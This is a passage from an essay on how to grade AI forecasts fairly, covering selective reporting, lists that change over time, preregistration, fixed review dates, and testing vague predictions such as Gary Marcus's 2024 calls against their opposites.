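An archived copy of a forecast solves the memory problem if somebody makes it early enough, because it proves only what the page said on the day it was archived. Todd links to a copy of his March 2025 article that was archived in February 2026, eleven months later. For Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, AI Forecast Ledger uses a university magazine's quotation from December 2022, and labels it as context that its AI models haven't verified. A copy also doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. For example, people agree on what Dario Amodei said about 90% of code but disagree about whose code he meant.

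To prevent selective reporting, the reviewer should list every qualifying forecast and say what happened to each. Suppose a reviewer reports eight of a person's 20 forecasts, six of them correct. The reported hit rate is 75%, but the rate for all 20 could be from 30% to 90%. State of AI Report's *Predictions* page opens with six of its "strongest calls", one of which it had graded only as partial. The same summary gives the totals for all 69 graded predictions, so readers can see that the six are a selection.

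A review's list of predictions can still change. On 15 August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 predictions, including one about AI agents earning revenue, which was removed by 4 September. The score stayed at one in five because that prediction was still pending, but its eventual outcome will no longer affect the score. Keeping withdrawn predictions on the list, with the reason for withdrawal, would avoid this.

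The date each prediction was added to the list also matters. The ledger added Hinton's in June 2026, five years after its deadline, and anyone choosing among predictions due in 2021 could by then know which ones had failed. A reviewer should score predictions added before their outcomes were known separately from those added after.

Psychology journals have tried a stronger version of this remedy, in which they accept a study before anyone knows the results. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, cites a comparison in which the share of positive results was over 90% in ordinary articles and about 50% in articles accepted this way. Researchers may use this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference. But a gap that large suggests that many negative results normally go unpublished. A reviewer of AI forecasts could also announce the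 list and the scoring method first, and promise to publish whatever the outcome. This wouldn't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions.

A fixed review date deals with the timing bias if the reviewer counts each question only after its deadline, even when the answer was known earlier. The ten even-odds forecasts would then have no score in June, and Todd's two benchmark misses would count from January 2027, at the same time as his revenue forecast. The drawback is delay, which is serious when people are making decisions about a technology that changes every few months. In the meantime, reviewers can report how many forecasts, out of all those made, actual results have already passed, or compare today's figure with what the forecaster expected for today.

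Reviewers can also say in advance what would change their verdicts, as the *Situational Awareness* scorecard does. This makes it harder to change the standard later, but the reviewer still chooses the standard. The scorecard puts the best open models three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, and the gap would have to reach 18 months to change its "Wrong" verdict. If the gap widened to a year, the verdict would stand, though many people would then think Aschenbrenner was partly right.

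Outside graders have no record of their own to protect, but they may have other interests. The scorecard's author discloses running a website that publishes it, and Luu discloses owning index funds and having once failed an interview at an AI lab. Outside reviews also may not be independent of each other. The March evaluation of *Situational Awareness* and the two-year scorecard both relied heavily on Claude to find and assess the evidence, so they could share its mistakes.

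For vague predictions, the most useful check is whether the reviewer would also have marked the opposite prediction correct. Marcus claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were right. A critic wrote an opposite for each and asked which version fitted the year better. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", the opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, and the critic thought the latter had clearly happened. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but trials were not adoption. Both could defend their answers because the prediction gave no number for "modest" and no test for "lasting".

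The critic gave a total of 3.25 out of seven but allowed that four or even five might be defensible. I think one of the zeros is too harsh. Marcus had predicted "no massive advance", adding in brackets that there would be no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The critic marked this false because AI models that reason at length before answering were a major advance. But the specific part of the prediction was in the brackets, and it came true. A prediction market had given GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. Full marks for that item would bring the total to 4.25.

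Writing the opposite of a forecast therefore also takes judgement, and an unfriendly critic can choose an opposite that is hard to beat. The test works best if the forecaster writes both the forecast and its opposite at the start. Marcus could have avoided any argument about the meaning of "modest" by forecasting that fewer than 20% of large companies would be using AI every week by December, with "20% or more" as the opposite.
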